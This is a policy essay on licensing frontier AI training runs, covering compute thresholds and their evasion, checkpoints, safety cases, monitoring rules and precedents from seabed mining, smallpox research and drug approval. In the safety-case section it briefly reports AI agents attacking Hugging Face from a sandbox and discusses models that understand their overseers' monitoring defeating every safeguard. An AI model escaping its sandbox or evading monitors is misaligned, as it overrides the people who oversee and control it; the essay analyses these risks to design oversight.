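Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second and might sustain 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14. At that rate, 20,000 chips would perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second and finish the run in 4.5 million seconds, or about 52 days.

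The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers calculate total training compute either from the model's design or from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. An approval body could ask for both figures. A developer that wanted to understate a run's compute would then have to falsify its design documents and chip records consistently.

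The guidelines allow an error of up to 30 percent in compute estimates, so a run that a developer estimates at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could exceed 10^25. A body with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP might therefore require applications for runs estimated at about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP or more.

The amount of computation also depends on the model's design, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. If the example model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time, the run would use 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth as much.

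Developers can also speed up calculations by using less precise numbers. The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Scher and colleagues count the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. Under either rule, a developer cannot reduce its total by switching to a less precise format.

### Ban thresholds and licensing thresholds

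A developer must apply to the body for approval of any run above a *licensing threshold*. Runs above a *ban threshold* are illegal, though the body may have the power to grant exemptions. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them, four of which specify thresholds. These are the MIRI draft, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025), and the "pause button" for AI training described in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). The table applies these thresholds, and those in current law, to the example run.

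| Proposal or law | Lower threshold (FLOP) | Ban threshold (FLOP) | Result for a run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | 10^22, approval and monitoring | 10^24 | Banned, at 36 times the limit |
| Pause button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | None | 10^25 | Banned, at 3.6 times the limit |
| *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) | 10^25, licence | 10^27 | Needs a licence |
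| *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) | 10^25, licence | 10^27 | Needs a licence |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, notification and safety duties | None | May proceed after notification |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | 10^26, reporting and safety duties | None | Not covered |

The 10^25 figure for the pause button is less firm than the others. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a ban, but Al Ramiah and colleagues give it only as an example of a ceiling that would trigger "higher scrutiny".

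If a licensing threshold is too low, developers and officials waste time on harmless runs. Setting a ban threshold too low is worse, because nobody gets the benefit of models that would have been safe. This is a reason to set the licensing threshold cautiously low and to ban only runs that the body could not responsibly approve on any evidence.

The MIRI draft bans much smaller runs than that. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at the draft's limit would cost only about a million dollars. It argues that the limit should be well below the point where danger seems likely, because nobody knows how much compute creating a superintelligence would take. This is persuasive if a single mistake could be irreversible and officials could not recognise a dangerous run from its application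 for approval. Someone who trusts case-by-case review more would prefer a higher ban threshold, as Miotti and Aguirre do.

### Why a fixed number ages

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a compute threshold works only while advanced models require large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Better training methods and data make both conditions less likely to hold.

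Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds that newer data suggest a much faster trend but gives no figure, so the last row of the table uses an assumed factor of ten a year.

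| Rate of progress | Reduction after three years | Compute needed to match the example model |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 6 times | 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Threefold each year | 27 times | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Halving every 5 months | 147 times | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Tenfold each year (assumed) | 1,000 times | 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP |

At all four rates, a developer could match the example model within three years while staying below a threshold of 10^25. At the threefold rate, this would take about 14 months. These rates are averages, and a single invention can reduce compute needs faster. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reduced them about sevenfold.

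People who call a threshold outdated may mean that it is too low or too high. In Europe, the complaint is mostly that 10^25 FLOP is too low. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany pushed to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. A higher threshold would fit the AI Act's aim of targeting models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. As the leading models grow, a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer among the leaders.

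An approval body concerned with a particular danger, such as AI help with building a biological weapon, would need to move its threshold in the other direction. A model that can give this help remains just as dangerous after more advanced models appear. Drafters therefore need to say whether the threshold should track the most advanced models or a fixed level of danger, or their successors will disagree about which way to move it.

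A falling threshold also becomes harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100 chips if nobody is hiding them, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. At the threefold rate, three years from now 1,000 chips could train a model that matches the example in about 39 days. At some point, lowering the threshold further would mainly restrain developers who obey the law anyway.

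The MIRI draft would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training. *Article VIII* of the version published with the book covers better methods for frontier models, training spread over many sites, methods suited to consumer hardware, and advances in making AI chips. Scher and colleagues argue that without such limits, home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring home computers unacceptable. Their reasoning is sound, but the limits have serious drawbacks. Much of this research also makes ordinary AI cheaper, and a government would have to police ideas as well as machines. If a body doesn't restrict this research, its threshold can only delay the spread of a capability.

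### What a pre-training threshold misses

Developers usually begin with *pre-training*, in which the model learns general patterns from a very large dataset. Later training, called *post-training*, makes the model more useful or capable. A threshold that counts only pre-training leaves several gaps.

One gap is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The total, 1.2 × 10^25, exceeds the EU threshold, although neither stage does alone. The law should therefore count all training that changes the model. It should also count the compute used to generate attempts, because the model may generate thousands of answers for every one that it learns from. The European Commission's guidelines already take this approach to private synthetic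 data, which is model-generated training material. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, it must count the compute for all 100. But the guidelines leave out the training of reward models, the separate models that grade a model's answers. An approval body could count that training too, since it can take substantial compute and directly improve the resulting model.

Modifying an existing model takes much less compute than pre-training one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning, a common kind of post-training, at typically less than 1 percent of the compute for pre-training. For the example model, that would be less than 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, here 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The MIRI draft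 would ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP.

The Commission's relative limit spares companies paperwork for minor changes, but it suits an approval body badly. The larger and more capable the original model, the more compute anyone may use to modify it without review. Several companies could also improve a model in turn, each using less than a third of the original training compute. It would be safer to set a fixed limit, perhaps 10^23 FLOP as in the MIRI draft, and apply it to the combined compute of successive modifications. Even this would not catch someone who removes a model's safeguards, which usually takes very little compute. The body would have to address that risk when it approves the original model, for example by restricting who can obtain the weights.

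In *distillation*, a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one. Suppose the example model generates 5 trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a model with 30 billion parameters. Generating the text takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the small model takes 9 × 10^23. The total is about half the EU threshold, because the guidelines do not count the compute used to train the larger model. If they did, the total would be about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold.

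Developers should need approval to distil a model that itself needed approval if they intend the copy to have broad abilities. This would be better than counting the larger model's compute in every case, because a company distilling a large model into a simple tool for sorting invoices would then need the same permission as one trying to reproduce most of the original's abilities. The larger model's permit could also forbid its developer to sell output in bulk for training other models. Neither rule would stop someone who collects the output secretly.

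A developer could also divide a run into stages. If it splits the example run into four parts of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, each part stays below 10^25. It might pause for a month between parts, give each a different name or have a subsidiary carry out the last one. Environmental regulators are familiar with this tactic. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice found that Ireland had broken EU law by setting size thresholds for environmental assessments without preventing developers from splitting projects to stay below them.

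The Commission's guidelines largely close this gap for AI. They treat all work on a model by the same provider, or on its behalf, as part of one lifecycle. If a developer trains several models and merges their weights, it must add up the compute for all of them. An approval body could adopt a similar rule and extend it to work by different companies:

- All computing that changes a model's parameters, or generates private data for that purpose, counts towards one total, whoever does it and however long it takes.
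- Anyone who starts from existing weights also takes over the total already spent on them, but may make modifications that together stay below a fixed limit.
- A developer must obtain approval before the stage that would take the total over the threshold, even if it originally planned a smaller run.

The second rule would be hard to apply to models whose weights are public, because a company may not know who trained its starting model or how. The body could publish a register of well-known models with an official estimate for each.

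Rules that count training compute don't cover what happens after training, when a finished model often performs better if it spends more computing time on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing threshold laws all apply only to training compute. It concludes that thresholds help identify models that may be highly capable but are not a complete system of regulation. This limitation is less serious for an approval body, because the threshold only has to identify runs that deserve a closer look, and the body can consider later use when it examines each application.

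### Alternatives to counting FLOP

A *capability trigger* would require approval for any model able to do certain dangerous things. This matches the purpose of the law much better than a count of operations, but officials cannot test a model before it is trained. Developers can forecast some test results from smaller models, and the Commission invites them in its guidelines to submit such forecasts when they argue that a model is harmless. The forecasts are weaker for abilities that no test measures well, and a developer that wants to avoid applying has an incentive to underestimate its model's abilities.

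A more practical capability trigger would depend on the developer's existing models. If the latest one showed a dangerous ability in testing, the developer would need approval for every later run meant to produce an equally or more capable model, regardless of the run's size. This would cover efficient developers that a compute threshold misses, but not a newcomer whose first model is already dangerous.

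*Developer size* is easy to check, as with the $500 million revenue test in the three state laws. Such a test spares small firms, but revenue indicates who can afford the paperwork and is a poor guide to what a model can do. A new laboratory with billions in investment and no sales would fall below the threshold, as would a government project. Size could reasonably determine a developer's fees, but not whether it needs approval.

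The *capacity of a data centre* is visible before training begins and does not depend on how a developer divides its runs. Koopmanschap and Barten list limits on processing speed, measured in operations per second, in three of the proposals. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence above 10^17 and ban clusters above 10^19, and Aguirre's limits are ten times higher. The MIRI draft would put any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips under monitoring. At peak speed, the 20,000 chips in the example perform about 2 × 10^19 operations a second. *A Narrow Path* would therefore ban the cluster, even though it would allow the example run with a licence.

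Limits on a cluster's speed can constrain developers more than limits on total compute. At 40 percent of its peak speed, a cluster at the limit of 10^19 FLOP per second would need almost eight years to reach the 10^27 FLOP at which *A Narrow Path* bans a run. But most large data centres are also used to answer customers' questions or do other work, which a strict speed limit would restrict too. Developers could also try to get around the limit by linking several smaller sites.

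A *list of permitted methods*, like the whitelist in the MIRI draft, directly addresses better algorithms, which a count of operations does not capture. Inspectors would have to recognise a new method in millions of lines of code, and the draft's definition of methods is broad enough to include how a developer selects its data. Developers also could not use a new method that makes models safer until the body added it to the list. A milder version would let developers use new methods but require approval at a lower compute threshold when they do. This would give the body early warning of rapid progress, though developers would keep disputing what counts as new.

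A body could combine these triggers. Total compute, counted across all stages, should remain the main one because a developer can apply it without the body's help. The body could also have the power to "call in" a smaller run if there is evidence that the model will be unusually capable, much as the Commission can designate a model below its threshold. It would have to give reasons and use this power before training began or soon afterwards, or small developers would never know whether their runs needed approval. Data-centre capacity could trigger a duty to notify, so that the body knows where large runs are possible.

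### Who may change the threshold

Whoever sets the threshold largely decides how much power the body has. By Epoch AI's May 2026 count, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would remove about five-sixths of the body's cases, even if its formal powers stayed the same. Lowering it to 10^22 would give the body authority over university laboratories and small companies that the founding governments may never have meant to regulate.

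In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold by a delegated act, which adjusts details of a law without a new legislative process. Either the European Parliament or the Council can block the act, normally within three months. The procedure is quick in principle, but the Commission was already preparing to brief member states on a change in September 2025, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the plans for 2026. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) still reported no commitment to update it, although experts and governments had asked for one and tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months.

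Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the compute threshold. They reject tests of dangerous abilities as the main trigger for approval because tests cannot reveal unknown risks, but they would use broad tests to adjust the threshold. When a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models had needed, the panel would lower the threshold, leaving a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise. This would tie each change to evidence, but developers may not reveal how much compute they used, and the choice of tests would attract lobbying.

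Under the MIRI draft, the Director-General's emergency change to the threshold lapses unless both the United States and China confirm it within 30 days. The four-state compact described earlier would have a similar problem if new rules needed broad agreement, because two reluctant states could block a change. If the threshold stays the same, a body that aims to control a fixed level of danger will cover fewer of the training runs that reach that level each year.

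Drafters could avoid this by making the threshold fall automatically. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP that fell by a factor of three each year would reach 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. The board could vote to slow or stop the decline if progress was slower than expected or the number of applications became unmanageable. Members that wanted a weaker body would then have to win a vote in public to stop the decline, whereas under a fixed threshold they only have to prevent a vote to lower it.

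The founding law should also set a minimum threshold, perhaps 10^23 FLOP, that the board could not lower without new legislation. Courts would be more likely to accept the delegation of power if the legislature had fixed its outer limits, and small developers would know that they were safe from a sudden change. Within those limits, technical staff could temporarily lower the threshold based on published evidence, subject to a confirming vote of the board. Raising it would take a larger majority. A run lawfully begun under the old threshold could normally continue, but the developer would have to apply for approval before adding another stage.

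## From application to decision

When a planned run exceeds the threshold, the approval body has to judge a model that does not yet exist. In the four-state example, the application was for 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while the largest run to have passed the tests used 2 × 10^26. The new run would take about 145 days on 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The body would have little evidence at the start and better evidence each week, so it should begin with a limited permission and extend it as results come in.

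### The completeness check

Staff would first check that the application contains what the reviewers need. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models in the United States, would require a "Training Authorization" before a large training run. The authorization would include the model's details, a timetable, estimates of how its abilities will progress, and proof that the agreed safety and security measures are in place.

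The International Seabed Authority asks for comparable material. The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) requires a mining company to submit an assessment of the likely environmental impact and a programme of baseline studies, which record the state of the sea before anyone disturbs it. The baseline for a training run would be the developer's best existing model, measured with the same tests the approving body will later use on the new one.

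Everything in the application file can exist before training, because the developer has already written the code, chosen the data and reserved the chips. Staff can confirm that the file is complete without judging whether the run is safe.

The time limit for a decision usually begins only when officials find the application complete, which gives them some hidden power to delay. As *Certified Safe* recounts, a 1938 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each time the 60 days began again. The company gave up in 1962, after the harm in other countries had become clear.

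Kelsey was right to keep asking for more data on thalidomide, but a hostile official could do the same to block a developer indefinitely without ever refusing its application. An approval body could guard against this by giving its staff two weeks to list everything missing from an application, and afterwards letting them raise only points that new information has made necessary.

### What reviewers can examine before training

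The most reliable evidence concerns things that already exist. Reviewers can inspect the data centre, try to steal a dummy file of weights, and test whether the night shift can shut down a training run. They can also evaluate the developer's earlier models and compare the results with what the developer predicted when it trained them.

Smaller runs provide a second kind of evidence. The developer can train a series of small models with the planned method and extrapolate to the full size. This works best for broad measures such as perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

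perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower one. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report describes accurately forecasting a closely related measure from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

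OpenAI's leaders now want to use perplexity, along with other tests, to set capability limits. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a developer would have to prove its safeguards adequate before its models passed each limit. An approval body could use such limits because reviewers could estimate before a training run whether the model would cross one. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

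A forecast of perplexity also reveals little about any particular danger. Reviewers might know that a model will predict text slightly better than the last one, but not whether it can design a pathogen. *Certified Safe* warns of "emergent" capabilities that appear suddenly as models grow. Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are, because some disappear under a different scoring method. But nobody can yet forecast dangerous abilities as reliably as perplexity.

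Later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, are easier to judge because they start from a model that reviewers can test. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. An approval body could demand the same evidence. This is a good reason to require separate permission for pre-training and for any large reinforcement learning run that follows, even if the developer plans both from the start.

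### What a safety case can and cannot show

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, treat a safety case as an argument for deploying a system, but before training there is no system to deploy. The developer should therefore defend a narrower claim, that this run, at this site and under these controls, will not cause a catastrophe before the next scheduled test. The argument would need at least four parts:

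- Thieves cannot copy the weights.
- The partly trained model cannot act outside the computers set aside for it.
- Staff will notice dangerous behaviour and can stop the run in time.
- The model's abilities will not outgrow these protections before the next test.

Reviewers can check much of the evidence for the first three parts in advance, because it concerns buildings, networks and procedures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar approach. OpenAI is less certain during training that a model will behave as intended, so it relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes (closed computing environments). It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

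The fourth part is a forecast, so inspection cannot confirm it. A sandbox that contains today's best model may not contain the next one, which may be better at escaping. OpenAI learned this in July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

Adding layers of protection helps, but the benefit is easy to overstate in a safety case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three safeguards fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if there is also a 5 percent chance that the model is skilled enough to defeat all three at once, the chance of total failure is at least 5 percent, fifty times the earlier figure. Reviewers should therefore ask what could defeat every safeguard together, and an obvious candidate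 is a model that understands how its overseers monitor it.

Safety cases have failed in older industries too. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe. An AI developer with billions of dollars committed to a training run has an even stronger incentive to start by assuming the run is safe. The body should pay its own experts to look for the weakest point in the developer's safety case, and should publish as much of their criticism as security allows.

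OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A good safety case could justify letting a training run begin under close supervision, but it could not show that the finished model would be safe to release, so the permit should explicitly exclude release.

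### How existing bodies decide

After the review, the members vote. Four existing arrangements show how much depends on the rules for disagreement and delay.

*Smallpox research.* Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may hold live smallpox virus. *Research with variola virus after smallpox eradication* (Moss and Smith, 2021) reports that these laboratories submit proposals for experiments to the World Health Organization (WHO). An advisory committee or its technical sub-committee debates each proposal, and permission is refused, or granted for a defined period and purpose. Some decisions need further approval. *7 recommendations on smallpox* (Miller) reports that WHO still had to approve the committee's advice to let the laboratories insert a marker gene into the virus.

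This system is the closest precedent for expert review of dangerous research, but it has just two applicants, both working for governments that agreed to the arrangement. Moss and Smith also note that scientists can now build related viruses from synthetic DNA, which weakens controls that rely on guarding existing stocks. Cheaper training methods could similarly weaken an AI permit system.

*Dangerous nuclear experiments.* Article 34 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), or Euratom Treaty, covers "particularly dangerous experiments". A government that plans to host one must take extra safety measures and first obtain the European Commission's opinion on them. If the effects are liable to reach another member state, the government also needs the Commission's assent. Like an international AI body, the article deals with experiments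 in one country that could harm its neighbours.

A weakness of Article 34 of the Euratom Treaty is that it does not define "particularly dangerous" experiments. When France resumed nuclear tests in Polynesia in 1995, the European Commission found no perceptible risk of significant radiation exposure and concluded that the article did not apply. A compute threshold for AI training avoids this kind of argument.

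The United States and Canada created the International Joint Commission through the *Boundary Waters Treaty* of 1909. With some exceptions, a dam, diversion or other project in one country that changes the level or flow of boundary waters in the other needs the commission's approval as well as permission from its own government. Each country appoints three of the six commissioners. If they split evenly, each country's commissioners report to their own government, and the two governments try to settle the matter.

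*Seabed mining.* The International Seabed Authority gives its experts far more weight. Its Legal and Technical Commission first decides by simple majority whether to recommend each application. The 36-member Council must approve a recommended application unless two-thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in each of its four chambers. Major consumers of the minerals, major investors in seabed mining and major exporters each have a chamber of four members, and developing countries make up the remaining chamber. If the Council does not decide within 60 days, the application normally counts as approved.

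| Body | Votes needed | Deadline | If it does not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO smallpox committee | Moss and Smith describe a debate but no voting rule | None described | No permission, so no experiment |
| European Commission under Article 34 | A majority of the commissioners, now 14 of 27 | None in the article | No assent, so no experiment |
| International Joint Commission | Four of six | None in the treaty | No approval, unless the two governments agree on a solution |
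| International Seabed Authority, after favourable expert advice | To reject: two-thirds of those voting and a majority in each chamber | Normally 60 days, but the Council can extend it | Approval |

Article 34 of the Euratom Treaty sets no deadline, but Article 37 gives the Commission six months to deliver its opinion on plans for disposing of radioactive waste.

### The same vote under different rules

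A tied vote can block a project or approve it, depending on the body's rules. A dam builder has no approval if the International Joint Commission splits three to three. In the Seabed Council, an 18-to-18 split approves a mine that the Council's experts support, because rejection would take 24 votes.

The chambers make rejection harder still. Suppose 34 of the 36 Council members vote to reject a mine, and the other two, both in the investors' chamber, vote to approve it. The investors' chamber is then tied two to two, so it has no majority for rejection, and the mine goes ahead.

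The four-state compact described earlier, whose board has three members from each state, illustrates the effect on AI. In the table, each state counts as a chamber under the seabed rule, the board's experts have recommended approval, and all members vote.

| Rule | 7 for, 5 against | 6 for, 6 against | 2 for, both from the host state, and 10 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority to approve | Approved, if 7 votes suffice | Refused | Refused |
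| Eight votes to approve, including two from the host state | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Seabed rule: eight votes to refuse, including two from every state | Approved | Approved | Approved |

Under the seabed rule, two members from a state that wants the investment could force the other ten to accept a training run, which would be a serious mistake for an activity whose dangers cross borders. The rule makes more sense at sea, where it assures companies that a political majority will not block a project after they have spent years and large sums preparing it. An approval body could give developers similar assurance by publishing its criteria and explaining every refusal.

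A demanding approval rule lets a few members block a project, as at Tahoe. The problem is most severe in the MIRI draft, which requires both American and Chinese signatures. The best arrangement for AI is probably close to Tahoe's current one, where a failed vote means refusal and an applicant can go to court if the agency misses its deadline. The deadline would need to be much shorter than Tahoe's 180 days, perhaps 60 days for a training run that goes well beyond earlier ones.

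### Conditions and checkpoints

A body that doubts an application can often approve it with conditions. The International Joint Commission can require works that reduce the harm from a dam. If the dam would raise the water level across the border, the commission must make sure people there have suitable protection and compensation. An AI body could similarly require developers to carry insurance for harm in other member states. Insurance would cover limited harm, such as an attack on one company's network, but no insurer could pay for a catastrophe.

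The most important condition would limit how far the run may go before the next test. In the example, the body could approve the first 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 58 days. Up to that point, the run would be no larger than one whose model had already passed, though better methods might still make the new model more capable. Further tests could follow every 1 × 10^26 FLOP, or about every 29 days. Reviewers could then test the model itself and check whether its abilities were growing as the developer had forecast. If the first forecast was badly wrong, they would have good reason to doubt the next one.

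Testing a partly trained model is still difficult. It may follow instructions poorly until post-training, so testers may have to fine-tune a copy to find out what it can do. Even then, they could underestimate the finished model. Article IV of the published version of the MIRI treaty partly addresses this by letting the agency also ask for the final trained model.

Stopping the run for every test would be expensive. At an invented but plausible price of $2 per chip per hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for a day would cost $4.8 million. The developer could keep training while the officials test the checkpoint. Five more days of training would add about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3 percent of the run. The body could insist on a full stop only if the last results were worrying.

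Between checkpoints, the body would depend on automatic monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule OpenAI adopted for its own staff. The monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the concern looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. A permit could make a rule like this compulsory and require that the body receive copies of the alerts.

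Some conditions could apply after training ends. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successors. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic itself plans to try only 14 days. A waiting period would give officials time to test a finished model before it speeds up the next training run they have to judge.

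### Suspension and renewal

Suspending a run does much less damage than halting most other projects. A half-built dam can deteriorate or flood, but a developer can save a checkpoint and resume from it later. The body can therefore make suspension easier than approval. For example, it could let its chief inspector stop a run for three days and let five of the 12 board members extend that to two weeks. A longer suspension should need a majority and written findings, because by then the delay would be costing the developer tens of millions of dollars.

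The permit should end at a set number of FLOP or on a set date, whichever comes first. To train past either limit, a developer should have to submit the latest test results and win a new vote. It should also have to reapply if it leaves a permit unused for several months, since the methods and evidence may have changed.

Renewal can easily become automatic. The Seabed Authority approves exploration for 15 years and must then grant extensions of up to five years if the company has tried in good faith but circumstances beyond its control have delayed it, or if economic conditions do not justify mining. These rules are sensible for a slow industry, but they do not take into account whether the activity now looks more dangerous than it did at the start.

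The smallpox committee faces a similar problem. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* records that the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, requires approved research to be "outcome-oriented and time-limited", but the work has lasted for decades. According to WHO, all the live-virus proposals that the committee's scientific sub-committee approved for 2013–14 were requests to extend existing approvals. The assembly planned to destroy the remaining stocks in June 1999, but has kept postponing the date so that scientists could finish their research. Each extension may have been justified, but a deadline does little to limit research if renewing approval is always easier than stopping the work.

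### The comparison with drugs and aircraft

Supporters of AI licensing often point to the FDA, which makes companies prove that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined this comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a combination of required experiments and a government licence that depends on the results. Applied simplistically, they argue, it would suit frontier AI badly, for four reasons:

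- The regulated product is hard to define. A drug stays the same molecule, but companies can keep modifying a model or connect it to new tools.
- The harms are deeply uncertain. A clinical trial can estimate how often a drug causes liver damage, but nobody has comparable data on loss of control.
- The risks may spread. A drug mostly endangers the patients who take it, whereas a model can harm people who have never used it.
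- Many parties share the work. One company may train a model, another may modify it, and a third may build a product on it.

Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval altogether. They suggest that governments might overcome some of these problems by learning from other forms of AI regulation and from better testing methods.

*Certified Safe* gives the strongest reply. It argues that frontier developers all follow a fairly standard process, that there are few models to review, and that only a regulator with access throughout development can guard against theft. It bases its proposal on aircraft certification by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rather than on drug approval. While a model was in training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for it, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. The developer could deploy the model only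 after those experiments succeeded. This partly answers the objection about undefined products, because each model would get its own requirements.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges that certification does less about uncertain harms. The main challenges it identifies include writing a complete list of requirements and designing experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them. The FAA can draw on centuries of physics and decades of accident reports, but it still certified Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to the company. Two crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI regulator with fewer experts would be tempted to rely on developers even more.

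The part of drug regulation most relevant to training runs is the review before human trials, which happens long before approval for sale. A company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and waits 30 days, after which the trial may begin unless the FDA orders a hold. Early trials usually involve a small number of people, and the company expands them as evidence of safety accumulates. Training with checkpoints would work in much the same way. However, the FDA permits trials by default, and its experts have seen thousands of them. An approval body would have only a handful of comparable runs to learn from, which is a reason to treat its silence as refusal, at least in its first years.

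American politicians and developers moved towards approval during 2026, but mostly for finished models. thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* recounts that in June OpenAI wanted the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models but not to approve or block them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, welcomed that limit. He thought mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency would be less likely to become a licensing system.

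*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that, by December, Congress had three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, so far only a discussion draft, would let CAISI make developers set limits on how fast their models' capabilities, or the resources used to develop them, may grow. Such a limit could stop a training run before it began, but most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. The third bill is a revised FRONTIER Act. None of the three would pre-empt stronger state laws, so they would leave more room for a compact than the July version of the FRONTIER Act did.

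Amodei's proposals of 30 November come closer to approval of training. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that developers would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model. InfoCom adds that the government could block training if capabilities had passed certain limits and safeguards had not kept up. Developers would not need permission for every run, but those near a limit would in practice have to satisfy an official before training. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing development was not enough, and pointed to his and Sanders's bill for a ban. His objection applies to any approval body, because such a body makes sense only if some frontier runs are safe enough to permit.

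### Whether prior approval is worth the cost

Prior approval pays if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds the cost of delay and wrongful refusal:

*p* × *d* × *H* > *D* + *W*

Here *p* is the chance that a run is dangerous, *d* is the chance that the review catches the danger, and *H* is the harm avoided. *D* is the loss from delay, and *W* is the expected loss from wrongful refusal, or the chance of refusing a safe run multiplied by the value lost.

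The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one run in a thousand is dangerous, the review catches 20 percent of those, and each would have caused $1 trillion of harm. The expected benefit per application is 0.001 × 0.2 × $1 trillion, or $200 million. A review delays the run by 60 days at $2 million a day, which costs $120 million. The daily figure is lower than the cost of idle chips because the developer can use them for other work in the meantime. If the body wrongly refuses 2 percent of safe runs, and each refusal destroys $3 billion of value, that adds about $60 million. The total cost is about $180 million, so the expected benefit exceeds it by only about $20 million.

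The next table changes one estimate at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Estimate | Low value | Net benefit | High value | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a run is dangerous | 1 in 100,000 | −$178 million | 1 in 100 | +$1,820 million |
| Harm avoided | $200 billion | −$140 million | $5 trillion | +$820 million |
| Chance that review catches the danger | 5% | −$130 million | 50% | +$320 million |
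| Length of delay | 30 days | +$80 million | 180 days | −$220 million |
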